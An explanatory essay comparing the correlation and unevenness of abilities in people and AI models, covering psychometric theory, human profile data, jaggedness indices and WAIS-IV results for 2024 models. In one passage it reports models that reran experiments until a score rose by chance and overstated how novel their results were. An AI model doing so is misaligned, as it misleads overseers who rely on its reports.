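# Are abilities correlated in AI models as they are in people? What test-score correlations show

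## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. Psychologists have reported this pattern for more than a century, and much of intelligence testing is based on it. Developers also test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks in a field such as mathematics, programming or visual reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the same pattern holds for these models.

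The best-known claim that abilities are not correlated in AI models as they are in people comes from Andrej Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of July 2024. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, pointed to models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. ChatGPT-4o counted two letters "r" in "barrier", which has three. Other models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, Karpathy wrote, "a lot of knowledge and problem solving capabilities are all highly correlated", and they "improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

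The image of jaggedness is slightly older. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, suggests that it probably came from a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it cannot do. Karpathy's particular examples have dated, though the contrast with people is still drawn. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that many of the weaknesses had gone by April 2026 and that Karpathy had never thought them fundamental.

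Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, restated the claim in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). Mitchell wrote that for humans, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that this isn't true for AI. Mitchell gives the example of a school word problem about picking kiwis. When researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to such problems (in this one, that five of the kiwis were smaller than average), every model they tested did substantially worse.

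Benchmark scores seem to contradict both Karpathy and Mitchell. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single statistical dimension accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmark scores across 156 models. For people's intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40–60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Whether the scores do contradict Karpathy and Mitchell depends on what "correlated" means and which of several claims they were making.

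### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of test-takers. If test-taker $i$ scores $x_i$ on one test and $y_i$ on another, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the group's averages. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1 the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. At $r = 0.5$, someone two standard deviations above average on the first test will on average be one standard deviation above on the second, with a good deal of scatter around that guess.

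The correlation formula subtracts each test's average from its scores and then divides by their spread. So a correlation doesn't show whether the group found one test much harder than the other, or whether the test-takers' scores were far apart or bunched together.

Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively across test-takers. Charles Spearman observed this pattern in children's school grades early in the twentieth century, and later researchers have replicated it many times across cultures and populations, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts. The pattern is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. *g versus c* describes an archive of hundreds of correlation tables from IQ tests, in which low, zero and negative correlations between individual items are common. The paper suggests dropping those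 items from later editions of a test, which may be sensible test design but would also make the pattern look more consistent than it is.

Spearman's explanation was a general factor: a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what a set of tests has in common. In human testing its name is *g*. The simplest version treats test-taker $i$'s score on test $j$, in standard deviations from the average, as

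$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the test-taker's position on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ (the "loading") is how strongly test $j$ depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that test. If these specific parts do not correlate with one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. So if all the loadings are positive, all the correlations between tests are positive too, which is a positive manifold.

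Researchers often use a stand-in, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists it among the best available measures of general intelligence if the test battery is diverse, and reports that two diverse batteries rank people in much the same order. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* points out that a positive manifold guarantees that every test correlates positively with this component. But any table of scores has a first principal component, so the informative result is the share of variance it captures. If ten tests do not correlate at all, the component captures 10% of the variance; if every pair correlates at 0.5, it captures 55%.

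We also can't tell from a large general factor what produced it. The most common interpretation is that *g* represents a real attribute of a person that raises performance on every test. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. In Thomson's account, *g* is a consequence of the correlations and doesn't correspond to any single ability. Conway and colleagues favour a modern theory based on Thomson's, but they note that both accounts can statistically explain the positive manifold.

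### Scores and abilities

Everything above concerns scores, while Karpathy and Mitchell wrote about abilities. A subscore is the result on one test or one part of a battery, such as mathematics or visual reasoning. The underlying ability is the capacity the subscore should reflect. Researchers can't observe that ability directly, so they have to infer it, and the inference can be wrong.

Mitchell cites a 2018 paper on a neural network that classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler for scale, and the network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture. Part of its accuracy therefore came from detecting rulers. Memorizing test problems can also distort a score. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse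 on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier problems had been in the data.

Human scores can also become weaker measures of ability after practice, even when the tasks stay the same. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults practise a set of memory and speed tasks on about a hundred days. Performance on the working-memory tasks correlated with reasoning ability on a standard intelligence test at 0.82 to 0.96 before the practice and at 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards.

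### Three claims that sound like one

Karpathy's short post makes three separate claims about people and implies that each fails for AI models.

The claim that subscores are "highly correlated" is about a group of test-takers. It means that those who rank high on one test tend to rank high on the others.

A profile is the set of all one test-taker's subscores at one moment, put on a common scale. The evenness claim is that the subscores in a human profile lie close together. Unevenness, or jaggedness, is the spread within a profile. Karpathy was describing jaggedness when he wrote that models do some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others, "by human standards".

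The growth claim is about one test-taker over time: abilities "improve linearly all together".

The invented scores below illustrate the difference between correlation and evenness. They are human-normed, meaning each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a human sample.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Gap within the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | 4 |
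| B | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| C | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| D | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

As a group, models A, B and C average +2 in mathematics and −2 in visual reasoning, and their distances from those averages are −1, 0 and +1 on both tests. The formula gives $2/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 1$, a perfect correlation. Yet each model is above the average person in mathematics and below in visual reasoning, with a gap of four standard deviations between its two scores. Models D, E and F have almost perfectly even profiles, but their correlation is $-0.02/0.02 = -1$.

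So abilities can be perfectly correlated across a group of models even when each model is extremely jagged, and they can have a correlation of −1 when every model is almost perfectly even. The jagged group is also more predictable in a useful sense, because the visual reasoning score in A, B and C is always the mathematics score minus four. Another model on the same line that scored +4 in mathematics would match the human average in visual reasoning.

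People confuse the two claims because they are linked in human testing. If two tests are normed on the same population, the standard deviation of the gap between a person's two scores is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is 1 when the tests correlate at 0.5, about 0.6 when they correlate at 0.8, and zero when they correlate perfectly. So when people are compared with one another, a higher correlation means more even profiles. This does not hold when models take tests normed on humans, because the models' averages on the two tests can differ by any amount. It holds again when the models are scored against one another. A, B and C then score −1, 0 and +1 on both tests, and their jaggedness disappears.

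Karpathy's claim therefore depends on the words "by human standards". He later softened the contrast in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), endorsing a drawing in which human intelligence "is also jagged in its own different way". In doing so he concedes that human abilities are also uneven, but he does not change the claim about correlation.

Two abilities can also grow together even when people who are better at one are worse at the other. Suppose three children score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) in arithmetic and reading at age six, and (5, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 5) at age ten. Every child gains four points on both tests, but at each age the correlation across the children is −1. Pooling all six results gives a correlation of about +0.71, only because the results at age ten are higher on both tests. A benchmark table that covers several years of model releases pools earlier and later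 models in the same way.

Schmiedek and colleagues designed their hundred-day study to compare the two kinds of pattern in real people. For each of the 101 participants, they calculated how scores on nine tasks varied together from day to day, then compared these individual patterns with the usual correlations across people. The individual patterns differed from one another and differed greatly from the group pattern, and the general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them. The researchers had reason to expect a mismatch, because different factors can cause the two kinds of variation. Genetic variants differ between people but stay fixed within one person, while something like the weather may affect a person's performance from day to day but contribute little to differences between people living in the same place.

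The participants were adults aged 20 to 31, and the changes were daily fluctuations and the effects of practice, so the study is not evidence against Karpathy's claim that children's abilities rise together until adulthood. But it does show that correlations between people can't establish that claim. Developers usually fix an AI model's parameters before release, so the closest equivalent to a growing child is one developer's successive versions of a model.

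Mitchell's version is closest to the correlation claim, because a correlation lets us predict one skill from another. But the kiwi example compares two wordings of what is, to a person, the same problem, whereas a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of problems. A model could fail an odd scatter of easy questions and still get the average that its other subscores predict, so high correlations between benchmarks wouldn't rule out this kind of brittleness.

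### Forecasting one field from another

In practice, people want to know whether an AI that succeeds in one field is likely to succeed in another. In late 2026 the pair of fields that mattered most was mathematics and AI research, because AI that can do AI research might speed up progress in all other fields.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, called mathematics "a preview of what will happen to AI research". Until recently, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That view changed largely because models improved so quickly at mathematics. They could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers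 within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The argument that success in mathematics will carry over to AI research depends on specifics of the two fields. Current models excel at well-scoped problems because they are very persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring areas. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence so far of models generating powerful new questions or opening new fields of mathematics. This limitation is serious in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but it should matter less to AI companies, which mostly want methods that measurably work.

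Five weeks before Patel's essay, the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of AI research ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both described their results as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research.

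Other results from that autumn look similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models could not yet take over Epoch's own work, judging by 11 realistic tasks. Yet they also report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. In November, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges.

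These findings conflict with Patel's forecast less than they seem to. A model that solves famous mathematics problems but fails to invent a training method has an uneven profile, and models A, B and C above show that an uneven profile is compatible with perfect prediction. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) itself describes such a profile, calling GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit Patel's videos. Evidence against the forecast would be models with better mathematics that were no better at research, or research scores that stayed flat while mathematics scores rose. Owen and Bye instead describe progress as exceptionally fast and write that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)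 also reports rapid improvement and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Epoch's follow-up illustrates the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, released after Epoch had built the task, achieved the highest score. But its training data probably included the paper on the human technique, and Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of that technique. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memorization, so it is poor evidence that the ability to invent new methods had grown.

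Patel's case for the forecast relies on a narrower link between mathematics and AI research than a general factor. Both fields offer plenty of results that a computer can check, and AI companies can train models against such checks. Through that link, success in mathematics would extend to AI research but not to video editing, at least until AI researchers, human or artificial, found better ways for models to learn. If mathematics and AI research instead rise together because both depend on a general factor, progress in mathematics is also a reason to expect better video editing.

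## Measure how uneven individual people are

Karpathy called AI models jagged "by human standards", so to test the claim we need to measure how uneven people are. We can do this with a short calculation from the correlations between tests.

Two mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance in a battery of tests, according to research summarized in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The general factor accounts for a similar share outside Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* combined 97 samples with 52,340 people, and the first factor explained an average of 45.9% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points between samples. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian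 adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive.

The percentage also depends on the statistic. If $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the general factor accounts for a share $r$ of the variance, but the first principal component captures $(1+(k-1)r)/k$, which is always more. The difference is large when there are few tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests, which correlated at 0.30 to 0.41. The first component captured 55% of the variance and the general factor 40%, the same figures that four tests all correlated at 0.4 would give.

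### From correlations to one person's profile

Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at $r$. In the one-factor model from the previous section, each loading is then $\sqrt{r}$, and a person's score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \sqrt{r}\,g + \sqrt{1-r}\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the part specific to that test, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The person's $g$ is the same in every score, so it moves the whole profile up or down without making it any less even. All the unevenness comes from the second term. The spread within a profile is therefore $\sqrt{1-r}$ standard deviations.

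For scores in standard deviation units, the expected variance within a profile is one minus the average correlation. This holds even if the one-factor model is false and the correlations are unequal. *Concerning the Determination of Trait Variability* (Preston, 1940) derives a similar expression from the number of tests and their correlations.

At $r = 0.475$, the middle of the usual range, the spread in a person's scores is 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap between a person's best and worst of ten tests is $3.08 \times 0.72 \approx 2.2$ standard deviations, or 33 IQ points. Someone of average overall ability might score 117 on their best test and 83 on their worst.

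| Correlation between tests | Spread within a profile (SD) | Spread in IQ points | Expected gap, best to worst of ten tests (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.475 | 0.72 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 3 | 10 |

Profiles flatten slowly as the correlation rises. Even at 0.8, far above what psychologists find in people, the best and worst of ten scores would typically be 21 points apart. The gap also grows with the number of tests. At $r = 0.475$, it is about 1.5 standard deviations for four tests and 2.7 for twenty. The spread doesn't grow in this way, so it is the safer measure for comparing batteries of different lengths.

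### Profiles of healthy adults

Neuropsychologists have good data on unevenness because they use low scores to detect brain damage, so they need to know how often healthy people get low scores. *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability* (Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 20 scores from each of 569 healthy Swiss adults aged 16 to 65. The tests covered memory, attention, planning and control, and spatial ability. After adjusting for age, gender and education, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each person's 20 scores. The median was about 0.76, close to the 0.72 from the formula.

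This check is rough because the paper reports the spreads, not the correlations. A spread of 0.76 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.42, slightly below the usual range. The lower correlation is plausible because adjusting for age and education removes some of the variation the tests share.

Individual spreads ranged from 0.40 to 1.275, and 6.2% of people had a spread above 1. Some of this variation is due to chance, which would put about 3% of people above 1 even if all the tests correlated equally and nobody was inherently more uneven than anyone else. *Concepts of Trait and Personality* (Allport, 1927) describes work by Hull on 35 talents and traits, in which some people's scores ranged twice as widely as others'. On average, scores varied about 80% as much within a person as across a group.

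People's scores are uneven enough that an isolated low score is normal. Among the 530 Swiss participants aged 20 or over, 73% had at least one score in the bottom 16% of the population. About 97% would have had one if the 20 scores were independent, and 16% if they were perfectly correlated. For the same reason, an uneven profile is weak evidence of illness. *Relative Subtest Scatter on the WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample* (Gontkovsky, Kreiner and colleagues, 2021) found only somewhat larger gaps between subtest scores in 638 patients, most of them with neurological, psychiatric or developmental disorders, than in healthy people.

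The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), from 2008, has ten core subtests, so it allows a direct check on the gap between a person's best and worst scores. *Prevalence of low scores and discrepancy of results on intelligence measure (WAIS-IV)* (Ružić and Matešić, 2024) examined the results of 700 Croatian adults. The columns below compare the paper's figures with what the formula's assumptions imply for ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.475.

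| Gap between best and worst subtest | Implied by the formula | Croatian adults |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 SD | under 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 SD or more | about 63% | 75.1% |
| 3 SD or more | about 10% | 21.3% |

Almost nobody has an even profile. Only 0.3% of Americans have all their subtest scores within one standard deviation, according to the original 2008 publication, which Ružić and Matešić cite. But the formula underestimates how many people have very large gaps, partly because Wechsler subtest scores are rounded to whole numbers. Three points make a standard deviation, so a gap of 5.5 points can count as 6. Subtests also form clusters, such as the verbal ones, whose members correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest. This probably makes extreme gaps more common than they would be if all subtests correlated equally.

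Averaging similar subtests reduces the unevenness but doesn't remove it. The WAIS-IV combines its subtests into four index scores, for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. About 75% of the Croatian adults had two index scores at least 15 IQ points apart, and 20% had two at least 30 points apart.

*Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* (Carroll, Odland and colleagues, 2011) reports lower rates from a simulation based on the correlations in the test's standardization sample: 49% for a 15-point difference, 35% for 20 points and 16% for 25. The Croatian figure fits the formula better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlate at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on the estimation method. If four scores all correlated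 at 0.55, roughly 70% of people would have a 15-point gap.

### Measurement error

Some of this unevenness comes from random error in the scores. A lucky guess or a lapse of attention changes one subscore without changing the others, which makes a person's profile look more uneven than their abilities are.

A test's reliability, $\rho$, is the share of score variance that is not random error. Error therefore contributes $1-\rho$ of the total variance within a profile, $1-r$, which leaves $\rho - r$ for differences between the person's abilities. With $r = 0.475$ and a reliability of 0.9, the spread falls from 0.72 to 0.65 standard deviations, or about 10 IQ points. With a reliability of 0.8, it falls to 0.57, or just under 9 points. At that reliability, someone whose abilities were equal would still have an expected gap of 21 points between the best and worst of ten tests.

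Reliability differs between tests. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) analysed the scores of 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Reliability was 0.91 to 0.94 for the mathematics test and 0.73 to 0.86 for the science test. These figures are based on how consistently children answered the questions within one sitting, so they don't count day-to-day changes in a child's performance as error.

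The same study provides evidence that much of the remaining unevenness is real. Bardach and colleagues separated each score into a general part and a part specific to its subject, such as mathematics, that persisted from year to year. The specific part accounted for almost none of the variance in mathematics scores when the children entered kindergarten and for about 17% by fourth grade. Over those years, the mathematics test's loading on the general factor stayed between 0.84 and 0.89. Random error in a single sitting can't explain a difference that lasts for years. Children seem to develop lasting strengths and weaknesses as they go through school, which complicates Karpathy's picture of human abilities improving "all together".

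### Ability level and overall scores

Spearman suspected that tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability. If so, their scores should vary more from test to test. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers.

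Even if this difference is accurate, it would have little effect on how uneven profiles are. If the correlations within each group were all equal, those shares would correspond to correlations of 0.34 for low scorers and 0.26 for high scorers. The spread within a profile would then be 0.81 standard deviations for low scorers and 0.86 for high scorers, using each group's own standard deviation.

Later evidence for Spearman's idea is mixed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* cites a meta-analysis that supported it, although only a little more than half of the included studies directly confirmed it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bardach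 and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that the general factor mattered slightly less at higher ability in 26 of 34 estimates.

Low motivation, illness or confusion about language may also explain the pattern. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that these can produce it. A person who is ill may do badly on every test, which puts them among the low scorers and strengthens the correlations there.

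Direct measurements of unevenness also conflict. In the Croatian sample, 50% of people with an IQ below 80 had a gap of at least two standard deviations between subtests, compared with 82% of those with an IQ of 120 or more, though the lowest group had only 54 people. In the Swiss sample, better performers had very slightly more even profiles (a correlation of −0.13). This result surprised Tanner-Eggen and colleagues because several earlier studies, including one by Schretlen and others in 2003, had found a relationship between overall performance and variability.

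Psychologists also disagree about whether an overall score is meaningful for someone with a very uneven profile. Ružić and Matešić note that the WAIS-IV manual advises against interpreting the overall IQ when two indexes differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations. More than a third of their sample of healthy people had a difference that large.

*Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* (Slaughter, 2023) tested this advice on 1,211 people referred to a university clinic, 616 of whom had significantly uneven index scores. In the uneven group, overall IQ still strongly predicted scores on academic achievement tests. The four indexes together improved the predictions, but any single index added very little.

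Slaughter's review of earlier work includes a contrary result from Fiorello and colleagues, who found in 2002 that the overall IQ of children with uneven profiles mostly reflected what was specific to particular parts of the test. They concluded that it did not represent the children's general ability. Other researchers criticized their method, and several later studies, like Slaughter's, found that overall IQ still predicted achievement.

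This is partly because the test-specific parts of a person's scores largely cancel when averaged. In the model above, they have a standard deviation of 0.72 on a single test, but only 0.23 in the average of ten tests. A person's overall position can therefore be fairly clear even when their subscores are far apart. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* ranks *g* among the best predictors of performance at school and work, and notes that tests with higher loadings on *g* generally predict this performance better.

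### The same people from day to day

All these figures describe how people differ from one another, and they are a poor guide to how one person's performance changes from day to day. Schmiedek and colleagues showed this with their hundred days of test results. They predicted each person's score on each task each day from that person's other eight scores from the same day, making about 90,000 predictions. Their predictions were most accurate when they used the person's own pattern of correlations. After they removed long-term trends, predictions based on the correlations across people were no better, for nearly every task, than guessing the person's usual score.

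For example, people with better memories tended to be somewhat faster at comparing strings of letters or numbers. But a person was not generally faster than usual on days when their memory was unusually good.

Gradual changes, such as improvement with practice, accounted for much of the general pattern within people. The researchers measured how evenly the nine tasks shared a common dimension, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The result was 2.93 for correlations across people and 2.08 for correlations within people. The within-person figure fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed the gradual changes.

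Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that on stressful days people may keep up their effort on the tasks they like and let the others slip. They could not test this because they had no data on motivation for individual tasks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other ages or longer periods. Someone who favours one task on some days and another on other days will show a negative correlation between the two from day to day. The same person may improve at both over years, contributing to a positive correlation across people.

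## Place a model's profile on the human scale

One person's scores on different mental tests typically spread by about 0.72 standard deviations. To tell whether a model's scores spread more widely, we need them in the same units. But benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which depends on how hard the questions are.

Percentage scores can make a model look more capable than it is by human standards. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave two tests of their own to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. It got 96% on multiple-choice vocabulary questions and 53% on finding what was missing from a picture. On the equivalent parts of the WAIS-IV, the intelligence test from the previous section, it was weak at both compared with people, at the 9th percentile for vocabulary and the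 0.1th for pictures.

### Human norms, percentiles and task demands

Human-normed scores avoid this problem by using human standard deviations as the unit. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a score of +1 on any test is higher than about 84% of people's scores.

A percentile gives that share directly, but percentiles bunch together at the extremes. The step from the 50th to the 84th percentile is one standard deviation, and so is the step from the 97.7th to the 99.9th. Percentiles also stop at 100, so a model that beats everyone in the human sample on two tests gets the same percentile on both, even if it wins narrowly on one and by a large margin on the other.

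Task-demand scales define a model's level on an ability as roughly the demand at which it starts to fail, so they don't need a human sample. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced rubrics for rating the demands of each test question. In *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o uses these rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation.

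These scales make questions comparable within one ability, but not between abilities. Prunty and colleagues note that a level-4 demand on working memory and a level-4 demand on understanding other people's beliefs may not be equally hard. Without human data, we can't tell whether a model's profile on these scales is uneven by human standards.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to reduce a human-normed profile to one number. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first convert the model's result $x_i$ on each test into a normed score and clip it at a limit $C$:

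$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the human average and standard deviation. With $C = 3$, the paper's example value, any score above +3 counts as +3. Clipping prevents one vastly superhuman result from dominating the profile. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores on $N$ tests:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z'_i-\bar{z}')^2}$$

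An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below the human average on every test. The highest possible value is $C$.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two tests: AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | Human average (SD) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, correct answers | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
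| AIME 2025, normed score | 0 | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, correct answers | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, normed score | 0 | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 0 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the scores. The gap shrank from 3.01 to 1.82 standard deviations, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 1.49 standard deviations on the visual puzzles but only 0.30 in mathematics.

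The mathematics score had little room to rise. A perfect result on AIME is +2.50 and a perfect result on ARC-AGI-1 is +1.57, so a model that answered every question correctly would still have an index of 0.47. Clipping makes no difference here because the maximum score on both tests is below +3. On harder tests, clipping could hide a lot of unevenness. A model with scores of +10 and +4 would have an index of 0 because both scores would be cut to +3. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance.

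### Compare the model with individual people

The human average has an index of 0 only because the calculation subtracts it from every score, so it would be 0 even if human abilities were completely uncorrelated. Morris and colleagues use averages as the baseline because, they point out, no single person is equally good at everything. This is reasonable for measuring how far a model's strengths differ from those of people in general, but testing Karpathy's claim requires comparing the model with individual people, who have uneven profiles too.

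If the two tests correlate at 0.5 in people, then by the formula given earlier, the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the average person's index is about 0.4. In that case, about 0.3% of people have a gap at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.01, and about 7% have one at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's 1.82.

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

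| Correlation between the tests in people | People with a gap of 3.01 or more | People with a gap of 1.82 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 2% |

We can't look up the real correlation, because the two human averages come from different populations. AIME is for top scorers on an earlier contest, according to Asia Maths Alliance's *amc result*. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) reports the ARC figures, which come from 1,729 people who did not have to qualify through a mathematics contest. So the example compares the models with strong young mathematicians on AIME and with a much less selected group on ARC.

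This probably makes both models look more even than they were. If the people who attempted the visual puzzles had also taken AIME, both models would almost certainly have reached the limit of +3 in mathematics. Their indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.26, and only about 1% of people would have a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

LeGris and Vong estimate that the human average on the puzzles is between 55.9% and 68.9%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's index could be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.61 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.73 to 1.01. At either end of that range, the index is lower for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two benchmarks.

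### Wechsler profiles of 2024 models

An intelligence test such as the WAIS-IV avoids the problem of mismatched samples, because its publisher norms all the subtests on one population. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues converted WAIS-IV questions into text and image prompts for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the answers by the test's usual rules. The researchers left out subtests that require drawing or handling objects, so the models have no score for processing speed.

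The table gives three of the test's index scores, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The last column shows the result of applying the DeepMind formula to each score, with a limit of 3.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Largest gap | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 92 | 2.7 |
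| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 89 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 95 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 98 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 64 | 2.0 |

For three scores that correlate at 0.55, a typical person's jaggedness index would be about 0.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most even profile of the six models, but its gap was still 64 points. If human scores followed a normal distribution, roughly one person in 50,000 would have a gap that large. The models' real gaps may have been larger, because several scores were at or near the top or bottom of the test's range.

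These results support Karpathy's July 2024 description of GPT-4o and other models. By human standards, their abilities were far more uneven than people's. But using one human sample doesn't guarantee measurement invariance, which means that a subtest draws on the same ability in a model as in a person.

The three index scores also hide differences within each area. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person on a visual puzzle about balancing weights but scored at the 0.1th percentile on finding what was missing from a picture.

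### A test of ten faculties

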